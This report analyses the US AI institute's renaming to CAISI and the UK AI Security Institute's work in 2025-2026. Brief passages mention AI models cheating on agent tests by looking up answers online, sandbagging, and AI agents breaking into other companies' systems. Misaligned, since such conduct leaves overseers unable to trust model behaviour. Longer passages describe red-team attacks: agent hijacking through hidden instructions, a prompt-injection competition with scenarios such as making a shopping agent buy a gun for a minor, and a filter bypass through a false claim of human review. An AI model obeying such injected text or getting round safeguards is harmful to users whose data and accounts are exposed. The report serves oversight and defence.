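The day after the announcement, Paulo Carvao of Harvard Kennedy School wrote that it confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards while moving the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation" (Carvao, 2025). He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because the secretary promised to free innovators from national security standards and, in the next sentence, to hold them to such standards.

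Carvao (2025) was more critical a month later, in an article of 3 July. He argued that the new name was "no accident" and marked a deeper change in national priorities. He contrasted a vision built on long-term risk reduction and public accountability with one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

Other accounts emphasised continuity more. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that CAISI would continue to work on guidance, testing and evaluations, though in support of the light regulation that Trump favoured. The government technology site MeriTalk noted that "safety" was no longer in the name but took Lutnick to mean that safety concerns would remain.

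NIST's leaders also presented the change as modest. A week after the announcement, Burkhardt (2025, *NIST Announcements*) told the advisory committee that CAISI would be industry's main point of contact and would stay within NIST. His slide left out foreign regulation, adversaries' systems and censorship. He may have been reassuring a technical audience or expected the staff's daily work to stay much the same.

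The table supports both readings. Most of the institute's practical functions survived, including some that sounded new, such as serving as the main point of contact for companies, a role Biden's memorandum had already given it. Carvao's contrast also overstates the difference between the old institute and its successor. From the start, Kelly had put national security first and argued that safety would speed up innovation by building trust. The old institute was also not a strong example of public accountability, since it never published its headcount.

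But Carvao was right about the direction. By March 2026, CAISI's five focus areas included supporting the adoption of American AI and tracking competition with China, and none mentioned safety (NIST, 2026).

The administration's strongest argument concerned foreign AI. An American company or agency considering a Chinese model has good reason to want a government test for backdoors, and the institute's earlier plans had concentrated on models from American developers. Lutnick also argued that the Commerce Department should use its scientific expertise to understand fast-moving commercial systems, a point Kelly would probably have accepted.

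His complaint about regulation is weaker, at least as a description of the institute, which had no power to regulate anyone. The department, not the institute, made the reporting of test results compulsory. But the worry that a voluntary tester might become a gatekeeper had some basis. Raimondo, in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo*, told the international network in November 2024 that "if we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released", though she insisted in the same speech that the institute was not a regulator. Only three weeks earlier, NIST's advisers had discussed how to stop the agency from becoming one.

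It is harder to tell what Lutnick meant by censorship, because he gave no example of anything the institute had censored. He may have meant the institute's interest in AI-generated content, or the plan to test for "harm to individuals and communities" that NIST had described to Congress.

### What lasted and what didn't

Most of what the institute had achieved by January 2025 depended on executive branch decisions. A president had ordered its creation and set its tasks, and NIST paid for it by moving money between programmes. Trump and Lutnick could therefore change its purpose without asking Congress. The agreements that companies had signed were not binding.

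TRAINS lasted best, growing from the six departments and agencies NIST named at its launch to more than ten by May 2026. This is most likely because both administrations cared about weapons and hacking, and the agencies involved had their own reasons to want the tests. The broader projects, such as research on how models work and common guidance with other countries, had fewer powerful users inside the government.

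An act of Congress might have protected some of this. For instance, it could have required testing for autonomy, and a commerce secretary could not have removed that requirement with a press release. The act would not have guaranteed money for that testing, however. In 2024, Congress supported the institute by letting NIST take funds from its other work, and cut NIST's budget that same year.

Biden's memorandum required the institute to report on its own progress every year. The first report was due around 21 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement. It would have gone to the national security adviser, with no commitment to publish it.

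## June 2025 to 2026: what CAISI has done under its new mandate

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept testing American AI models but stopped publishing detailed results about them. The evaluations it published were of Chinese models. More American companies agreed to let CAISI test their models, while its basic budget stayed at about $10 million a year. In 2026 it lost two directors in four months, and White House officials began to take over its management.

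### What CAISI published

In early June 2026, NIST's list of news from both bodies had 10 items from US AISI and 11 from CAISI. The table adds four CAISI items that were missing from the list or came later: evaluations of three Chinese models and a set of agreements with American companies.

| Type of item | US AISI, July 2024 to early 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of Chinese models | 0 | 5 |
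| Evaluations of American models | 2 | 0 |
| Joint work with American developers | 0 | 1 |
| Standards, guidance and measurement | 3 | 4 |
| Requests for information | 0 | 1 |
| Agreements, partnerships and taskforces | 2 | 3 |
| International network | 2 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 1 | 0 |

The count is rough because NIST's summaries are a line long and its list omitted at least one CAISI evaluation. The count also leaves out technical posts. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* covers competitions to attack AI systems and the ways models cheat in tests of agents, for instance by looking up an answer online instead of solving the task.

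CAISI shifted to Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. Chinese models are also easier to write about, because most were open-weight, so anyone could download and test them, whereas American companies share unreleased models in confidence. But US AISI faced the same confidentiality problem in 2024 and still published scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

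Much of CAISI's work on standards would have suited the old institute. NIST AI 800-3 recommends that testers state the statistical model behind their analysis. That would have helped readers of the 2024 joint reports, which used small sets of hacking tasks. NIST AI 800-4 lists the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. CAISI also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that partnered with the UK taskforce in 2023.

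Other projects mainly serve Lutnick's aim of getting more people to use American AI. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out a plan for industry to write common standards, so that agents from different companies can work together securely. CAISI asked the public for information on agent security by 9 March 2026 and planned sessions on barriers to adoption, starting in April. This work serves both safety and adoption, since an agent that a stranger can hijack is dangerous and hard to sell. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reports that in March CAISI also agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI tools before and after federal staff start using them.

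### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

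| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance, averaged over 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
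| Propaganda | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

The hijacking result is the most useful for a company choosing a model. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. NIST's announcement includes only the ratio of DeepSeek's hijacking rate to the American models' rate, about 12 to 1, and not the rates themselves. A 1% rate on American models would mean about 12% on DeepSeek's, which a cautious company might be able to manage, but a 5% rate would mean about 60%.

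The jailbreaking figures cover one common technique, so the 8% shows only that American models resisted that attack. In 2024, British testers got past Claude's safeguards far more often.

CAISI's choice of comparison models also affects the results. GPT-5 and Opus 4 run only through their developers or approved cloud services. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers can't use either, so its relevant American comparison is gpt-oss, the only one of the four with public weights. The finding on cost is weaker still, because it shows that one American model was cheaper than V3.1, and a customer can infer little from that about the price of the other three.

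Lutnick's claims in NIST's announcement went well beyond these results. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The test scores are some evidence that it is dangerous, at least for agents, but whether it is shortsighted depends on trade and foreign policy. He also described the work as an evaluation of American against "adversary AI", a phrase that *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (South China Morning Post, 2025) highlighted. Lutnick had told CAISI to ensure American dominance of international AI standards, so foreign readers had good reason to ask whether CAISI was a neutral judge of foreign products.

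In November 2025, CAISI judged that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading American models, but added that more Chinese companies were reaching the frontier of open-weight AI. In April 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

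Three months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described a Chinese model as probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. Overall, the model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The publication of such favorable results about a Chinese competitor is some evidence that CAISI's staff are independent, although reports of a shrinking US lead can also help a government that wants support for a technology race.

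### Kimi K3 and the joint test with Britain

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, in time to warn defenders before anyone could download the model.

The testers first used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must turn a known flaw into a working attack and gets credit for intermediate steps such as reproducing a crash. The highest step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

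Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never reached the highest step, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the most capable American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the two best models finished it six and seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the better measure.

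UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and listed several limitations. The way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests they could run. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The testers also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which may understate the ability of a model that uses many tokens per step.

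The testers' overall ranking needs particular care because Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, and so from flaws in a single piece of software. The testers adapted item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of models together, so they could place models on one scale even if the models attempted different tasks. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance.

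The gap may also be less reassuring than it looks. The testers measured the American models' maximum capabilities by switching off their outer safeguards, which customers can't normally do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from it than from a stronger American model that refuses.

Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers had no power to stop the release and had not asked Moonshot to wait. The value of their assessment was the advance warning it gave defenders. The UK institute had already estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

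This public evaluation was better than the DeepSeek one. It included error bars, a detailed account of its limits and a comparison with a rival open-weight model, and it carried no quote from a politician. It also showed that British and American testers could still work together, despite Lutnick's instruction to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

### American models, tested in private

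In 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with US AISI. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and security research, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Testing before release was still part of CAISI's work, although Lutnick had left it out of his June 2025 statement.

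The Commerce Department removed a description of these three agreements from its website the same month without explanation, according to Transformer's July 2026 assessment, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. NIST's list from early June does not mention them either. The agreements may still have been in effect. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden.

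The evidence that the two older partnerships continued is stronger than the evidence about their terms. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model shortly before the company had to take it offline in 2026. NIST's list also includes a post on CAISI's work with leading American developers, which the AI Action Plan called for.

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The fullest account is *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from The Standing, a little-known site. It names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials responsible, and links the halt to an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, companies would still submit models, but the work would move towards a classified system run by national security agencies. Transformer also reported the halt.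 By August members of Congress were asking about it, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026).

The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out in July, so the halt was not complete. Officials may have made exceptions for Chinese models, or the ban may have covered only tests of American ones. Either way, the public could still learn about flaws in foreign models while results on American ones stayed secret.

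The Standing wrote that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations before the halt. That is almost certainly wrong, because the count above includes only five from before June 2026, two of them by US AISI. The figure more likely refers to completed tests, most of which the public never saw.

Classified testing has an advantage, because testers on a secure government system could ask directly about a weapon instead of a harmless substitute. But outsiders could not judge how good the test was, and the companies' customers would not learn the results.

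The TRAINS taskforce also survived and had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. That growth may be modest, since the taskforce began with eight members rather than six if the Pentagon's AI office and the federal cybersecurity agency are counted separately. NIST reported the expansion without naming the new members or describing any test they ran, so its report is an input claim.

### Money and directors

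The Associated Press reported that CAISI's regular budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart received. Transformer put the 2026 total at about $15 million, because CAISI could also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer estimated that the UK institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both funding comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

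*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the vendor Granted AI, reports that the $10 million matched the previous two years' allocations and that Congress had rejected deep cuts the administration proposed. A vendor's blog post is a weak source, but if it is right, Congress protected CAISI from cuts sought by the same administration that gave it its new mission, without adding money for the extra work.

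CAISI's leadership was less stable than its funding. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term (MeriTalk, *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*). Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months.

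NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The post still had no permanent head in November. The technical staff included Paul Christiano, who had advised the UK taskforce in 2023 and now led CAISI's work on AI safety. Transformer called the team one of the strongest technical groups in Washington.

Four senators, two from each party, introduced a bill in February 2026 to write CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In June the House science committee advanced a separate bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte's bill would double CAISI's regular budget to $20 million, require a study of whether to move it out of NIST, and change its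 name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) puts measuring the risks of AI first among the centre's duties.

### Decisions made elsewhere

CAISI had little influence on the administration's hardest decisions about AI in 2026. The government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved. Fall was briefed on the Anthropic model's technical abilities and met with the company, but the president's advisers and cabinet members fought over the outcome.

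Transformer also reported that, in the documents published alongside these models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI's smaller team may have found fewer. But CAISI may also have reported its findings privately or under classification, so the comparison is better evidence of who received public credit than of who was more skilled.

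The White House accord of 29 September did not clearly give the centre a larger role. The companies that signed it agreed to let "independent auditors" check whether their AI systems worked as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role remained for government testing if companies hired their own evaluators. Government testers could check the auditors' work, or test for weapons risks that private firms can't assess, but the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord, the Associated Press reported.

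On 4 October Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and none of the four comes from CAISI. CAISI was already changing its name again, and that autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its NIST web page lists the six tasks that Lutnick set in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The page also lists news, but does not review what the centre has achieved.

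The change in management mattered more than the new name. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a 12 October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where officials make decisions about AI.

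That is a reasonable answer to the problem of the summer, when the people with technical knowledge were far from the decision. It might also bring the centre more money. Critics told Associated Press that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry. There is no public example of this, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because American results are secret.

### The hopes and fears of June 2025

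Some observers were optimistic when Lutnick announced the first name change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented it as a continuation of the institute's core mission. A draft of the announcement from days earlier had kept largely the same responsibilities and even the word "safety", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

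The optimists were mostly right about the testing. CAISI kept working with American developers before they released their models, signed up three more developers, and continued to cooperate with Britain. It also ran the tests of foreign models that Lutnick wanted, and the later tests were careful enough to be useful outside the United States.

The centre served the public less under its new mandate, as pessimists had predicted. In July 2025, Carvao warned that public accountability was giving way to speed and competitiveness. A year later, Americans could read a detailed government assessment of a Chinese model but not of the models most of them used.

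Some evidence also supports the fear that CAISI would neglect loss of human control. Its posts on cheating and its work on agent security are relevant to the problem, but none of its five published evaluations focused mainly on loss of control. In 2025 Lutnick could plausibly leave it out of a list of "demonstrable risks", but by October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. In late November the centre's mandate still listed only cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

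## 2025: the UK institute's new name and its list of ten achievements

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. His department dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit and added crime, but most of the institute's research continued. In December its new director, Adam Beaumont, published a list of ten achievements for the year. Only one, helping AI companies fix critical flaws, is mainly about a change outside the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic both support this claim, but neither confirms Beaumont's figures, and Anthropic also credits the American centre.

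### What Kyle removed and added

The UK government announced the new name in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory would help assess frontier models. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which officials said made its focus "clearer than ever".

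Kyle also said in the release that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had been doing little about bias. Its main published results suggest this was the case, since neither the May 2024 tests nor the joint reports on Claude and o1 measured bias. But the original plan had included it. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Rishi Sunak had wanted the institute to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Kyle was therefore mostly withdrawing a promise on which the institute had made little progress.

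Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" by the cut. He pointed to scandals over biased AI systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and feared that neglecting such harms would turn the public against AI. He also told Fortune (2025) that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms the institute would no longer cover.

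Ten days after the announcement, Kyle told the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. As he described them, neither involved testing frontier models for bias. He also claimed that the change brought the institute into line with public expectations, but cited no survey.

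Two other criticisms are weaker. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact worried that the government was turning away from the question of what data AI models are trained on. The question matters, but the institute had never had the access to answer it. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to using frontier AI in defence. Kyle's letter gives the laboratory a narrower job, helping the institute assess what models can do in science with both peaceful and military uses.

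Ian Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, said its focus had been on security "from the start". That is mostly fair, since its published tests had dealt mainly with weapons and hacking. But in February 2024 he had listed societal impacts as one of its four areas of testing.

### A security institute that still studied safety

The new name would suggest that the institute had given up on loss of control and the wider effects of AI on society. It hadn't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six kinds of risk:

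- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, which includes chemistry and biology
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems that escape human oversight
- societal resilience, meaning how well the country copes as AI spreads
- human influence, such as manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots.

The institute had added a team on criminal misuse in February, and it described its work on societal resilience as new for 2025. Through that work, it planned to track overreliance on AI, threats to jobs and the mass spread of AI-generated content. The critics were therefore right about bias but too pessimistic about social harms in general.

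The agenda also covers alignment and control, which most researchers would call AI safety. Alignment means building systems that don't try to do serious harm, and control means restricting and monitoring systems so that they can't do it even if they try. The institute wrote that no known method could reliably stop a sufficiently capable AI from getting around its safeguards and causing harm. Four weeks later, the US commerce secretary left autonomy off his list of risks when he renamed the US institute.

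The remit became clearer on one point, because nobody would now expect the institute to study bias. But the new name describes the institute's work less clearly than the old one, since few people would guess that a security institute studies whether users grow attached to chatbots.

Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". This was useful because a programme that depended on companies' permission would concentrate on the companies that gave it, whereas anyone can test a model with public weights without permission.

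### The ten achievements

Beaumont published his review on 22 December 2025, a few months after joining. The table classifies each achievement in the review by its main claim.

| Achievement | Type | Evidence Beaumont gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First Frontier AI Trends Report | Output | The published report |
| 2. More AI systems tested than ever before | Output | Over 30 models, a self-replication benchmark, a paper in *Science* |
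| 3. Better science of evaluation | Output | New statistical methods and ways to analyse records of agents' behaviour |
| 4. Critical vulnerabilities found and fixed | Outcome | Work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 "vulnerabilities" in agents |
| 5. Wider range of free testing tools | Output | Use by governments, companies and academics, without figures |
| 6. Investment in outside research | Input | "Thousands of proposals" |
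| 7. Government prepared for future AI | Output | Exercises and briefings |
| 8. More international collaboration | Output | The international network's new name and focus |
| 9. Closer work with developers | Input | A partnership with Google DeepMind and agreements with three other companies |
| 10. A stronger institute | Input | Growth, culture and leadership, without figures |

That makes six outputs, three inputs and one outcome, though a generous reader could count two of the outputs as outcomes. If other governments use the institute's evaluation tools, that is a small outcome. Beaumont called them the most widely used "government-backed" evaluation tools, but few governments make any. He also wrote that the exercises ensured Britain would not be "caught off guard" by advances in AI. That would be a very important outcome, but he gave no example of a plan or decision that an exercise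 had changed.

Beaumont overstated the first achievement on his list when he wrote that the institute had "for the first time" put hard numbers on what the most advanced systems can do. The institute had already published scores in May 2024 and, with its US counterpart, in November and December that year. The Trends Report was the first to show how the institute's results had changed over two years.

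The ninth achievement is an input because an agreement only gives the institute access, which someone still has to use. The companies' agreements with the government covered more than testing. Officials had announced the Anthropic agreement in the same press release as the institute's new name, presenting the agreement as a way to improve public services and help the economy grow. Beaumont noted that the agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all included commitments to work with the institute. These broader agreements may give testers some leverage, but they also give ministers another reason to keep the companies happy.

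The commitments evidently allowed the companies to withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the institute therefore missed the chance to influence the safeguards before anyone used the model.

### Over 30 models

The figure under the heading "We tested more frontier AI systems than ever before" is a running total, which can only rise, so it doesn't show whether testing sped up in 2025, as the heading suggests. By its own count in November 2024, the institute tested 16 models in its first year. If the new total was between 31 and 35, it tested 15 to 19 more in the next 13 months, which is about the same pace.

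The tests may well have become more thorough. Beaumont mentioned deeper work on hacking, chemistry, biology and alignment, and experiments to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. But readers couldn't confirm the improvement, because the institute still had not published a list of the models it had tested or said how much testing each received.

### 76,000 people and a chatbot

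The figure from the persuasion study is much easier to confirm. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Five of the ten authors listed the institute as an affiliation, and the others came from universities in Britain and the United States.

Participants rated their agreement with political statements, talked to one of 19 AI models and rated the statements again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

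The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by nearly 12 percentage points. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

The study is most useful for separating the possible causes of persuasion. Using personal information to tailor arguments, which many people fear AI will do to voters, added only about 0.4 points on average. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Telling models to use facts and evidence helped more, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Additional training for persuasion made a small open model that could run on a laptop as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

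This finding is useful for policy because, if persuasion depends more on training and instructions than on model size, a government can't prevent AI propaganda just by watching the few companies with the largest models. But Beaumont did not say that a minister or company had acted on it, so the study, though good, remains an output.

The AI Security Institute also simplified the result in its Trends Report. It wrote that persuasiveness rose with model size both in the open models its researchers had trained uniformly and in the companies' own models. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found a reliable increase only in the first group. For the companies' models, they estimated a rise of 0.3 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a range from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 1.9.

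### What counted as one of 62,000 vulnerabilities

Beaumont wrote that an exercise with Gray Swan, an American AI security company, had "identified 62,000 vulnerabilities across sectors". The figure comes from a public competition in March and April 2025, which the organisers described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to trick AI agents into breaking their rules, and over 62,000 of those attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded.

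The organisers set up 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the attacker had to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. In another, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14 years old, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun. Attackers could address the agent directly or hide instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page or an email. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27% of sessions on average, compared with 6% for direct attacks.

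The organisers counted one success each time an agent broke a rule, so the same trick could count many times if it worked on several models or in several scenarios. There were at most 968 pairings of the 22 models and 44 scenarios, so each pairing had at least 64 successes on average. An AI system judged the attempts first, and human experts from the British and American institutes ruled on appeals.

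The number of distinct flaws was certainly much lower than 62,000. The researchers found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across many scenarios. One template succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The organisers also offered $171,800 in prizes, partly for the number of successful attacks, so participants had good reason to reuse attacks that worked. A longer contest with more prize money would have produced a bigger total even if the agents had been no weaker.

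A later competition, which the institute also sponsored, used a stricter count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) removed duplicate attacks on the same model in the same scenario, which left 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts. The success rate of 3.2% was close to the earlier one, but 8,648 sounds much less alarming than 62,000. Even this method would count two attacks that differed by a single character as separate successes.

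Beaumont could have used a better figure from the same study. All 22 models broke their rules in every kind of scenario they faced. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models, most of which failed in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. More capable models were not much safer. These results support a clear warning to any business that plans to give an agent access to customer records.

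The institute's own share of the work is harder to judge, because members of the public found the attacks, Gray Swan ran the platform, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also sponsors. Developers seem to have found the exercise worthwhile, since the same three companies joined the institute as partners in a related competition that Gray Swan held six times between late 2025 and August 2026 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

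### The flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

The review's strongest claim is that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse uncovered "dozens of vulnerabilities" and led to "concrete mitigations". Both companies had published their own accounts of the work on 12 September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes a cycle of testing that began in May and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute's testers attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

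The testers had far more access than British officials had in 2023, when they settled for a chat window. OpenAI gave them versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI system that monitors users' conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI wrote that some led to product changes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of its filters. For example, the testers found settings that let harmful material into or out of the system without triggering a check, and OpenAI corrected them.

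OpenAI did not say that every report led to a fix, and it gave no dates for individual fixes. The work also continued as its products came out. Its account therefore does not establish that it fixed a dozen flaws before it released GPT-5.

Anthropic's account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), contains the best example. Government testers devised a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations so that Anthropic's filters missed them. The company redesigned the structure of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks, rather than just blocking that one. Testers also got past a filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched that weakness.

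The redesign comes close to good evidence of counterfactual impact, because Anthropic learned of the problem from outside testers and made a large change in response. But the company credited the British and American testers together, so outsiders cannot tell which team found what. It gave no date for the redesign and no comparison of the filters before and after. It might also have learned of the weakness without these testers, through its bug bounty programme, which pays members of the public to report flaws.

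Neither account fully supports the word "dozens". OpenAI said the British institute had reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. Anthropic mentioned "a range" and described five kinds. Together, the accounts may cover at least two dozen separate flaws, and the testers could have found more between September and December, but Beaumont gave no breakdown.

The American centre, CAISI, had a better-documented success in the same period. Its testers found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. They then combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could let a hacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of learning about it. The British claims would be much more convincing with this level of detail.

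It is also unclear how much harm the British fixes prevented. OpenAI acknowledged that the institute had tools and information that real attackers would lack, so criminals would have struggled to find some of the flaws. The institute was also one of several testers. OpenAI wrote that the institute's work complemented other testing of its biological safeguards, which included more than 5,000 hours in three campaigns.

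Biology was still a sensible place to look. OpenAI had decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, so a failure of its safeguards could have been serious. After the launch, SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5. Their claims are a reason not to assume that the improvements protected the whole model, though they don't show that the biological safeguards failed.

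No independent party seems to have confirmed the improvement. OpenAI cited the UK AI Security Institute's opinion that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The institute's own short note, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, gave no figures and referred readers to the companies. OpenAI and the institute were each relying on the other to support the claim, and both benefited from it.

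Even so, the institute very likely helped fix real flaws. The companies described specific weaknesses and changes, and Anthropic had little reason to invent a story in which outsiders defeated its filters. This evidence is considerably better than what existed in January 2025, when TIME concluded that the institute had not yet shown that its testing made AI safer.

### How the institute made its Trends Report

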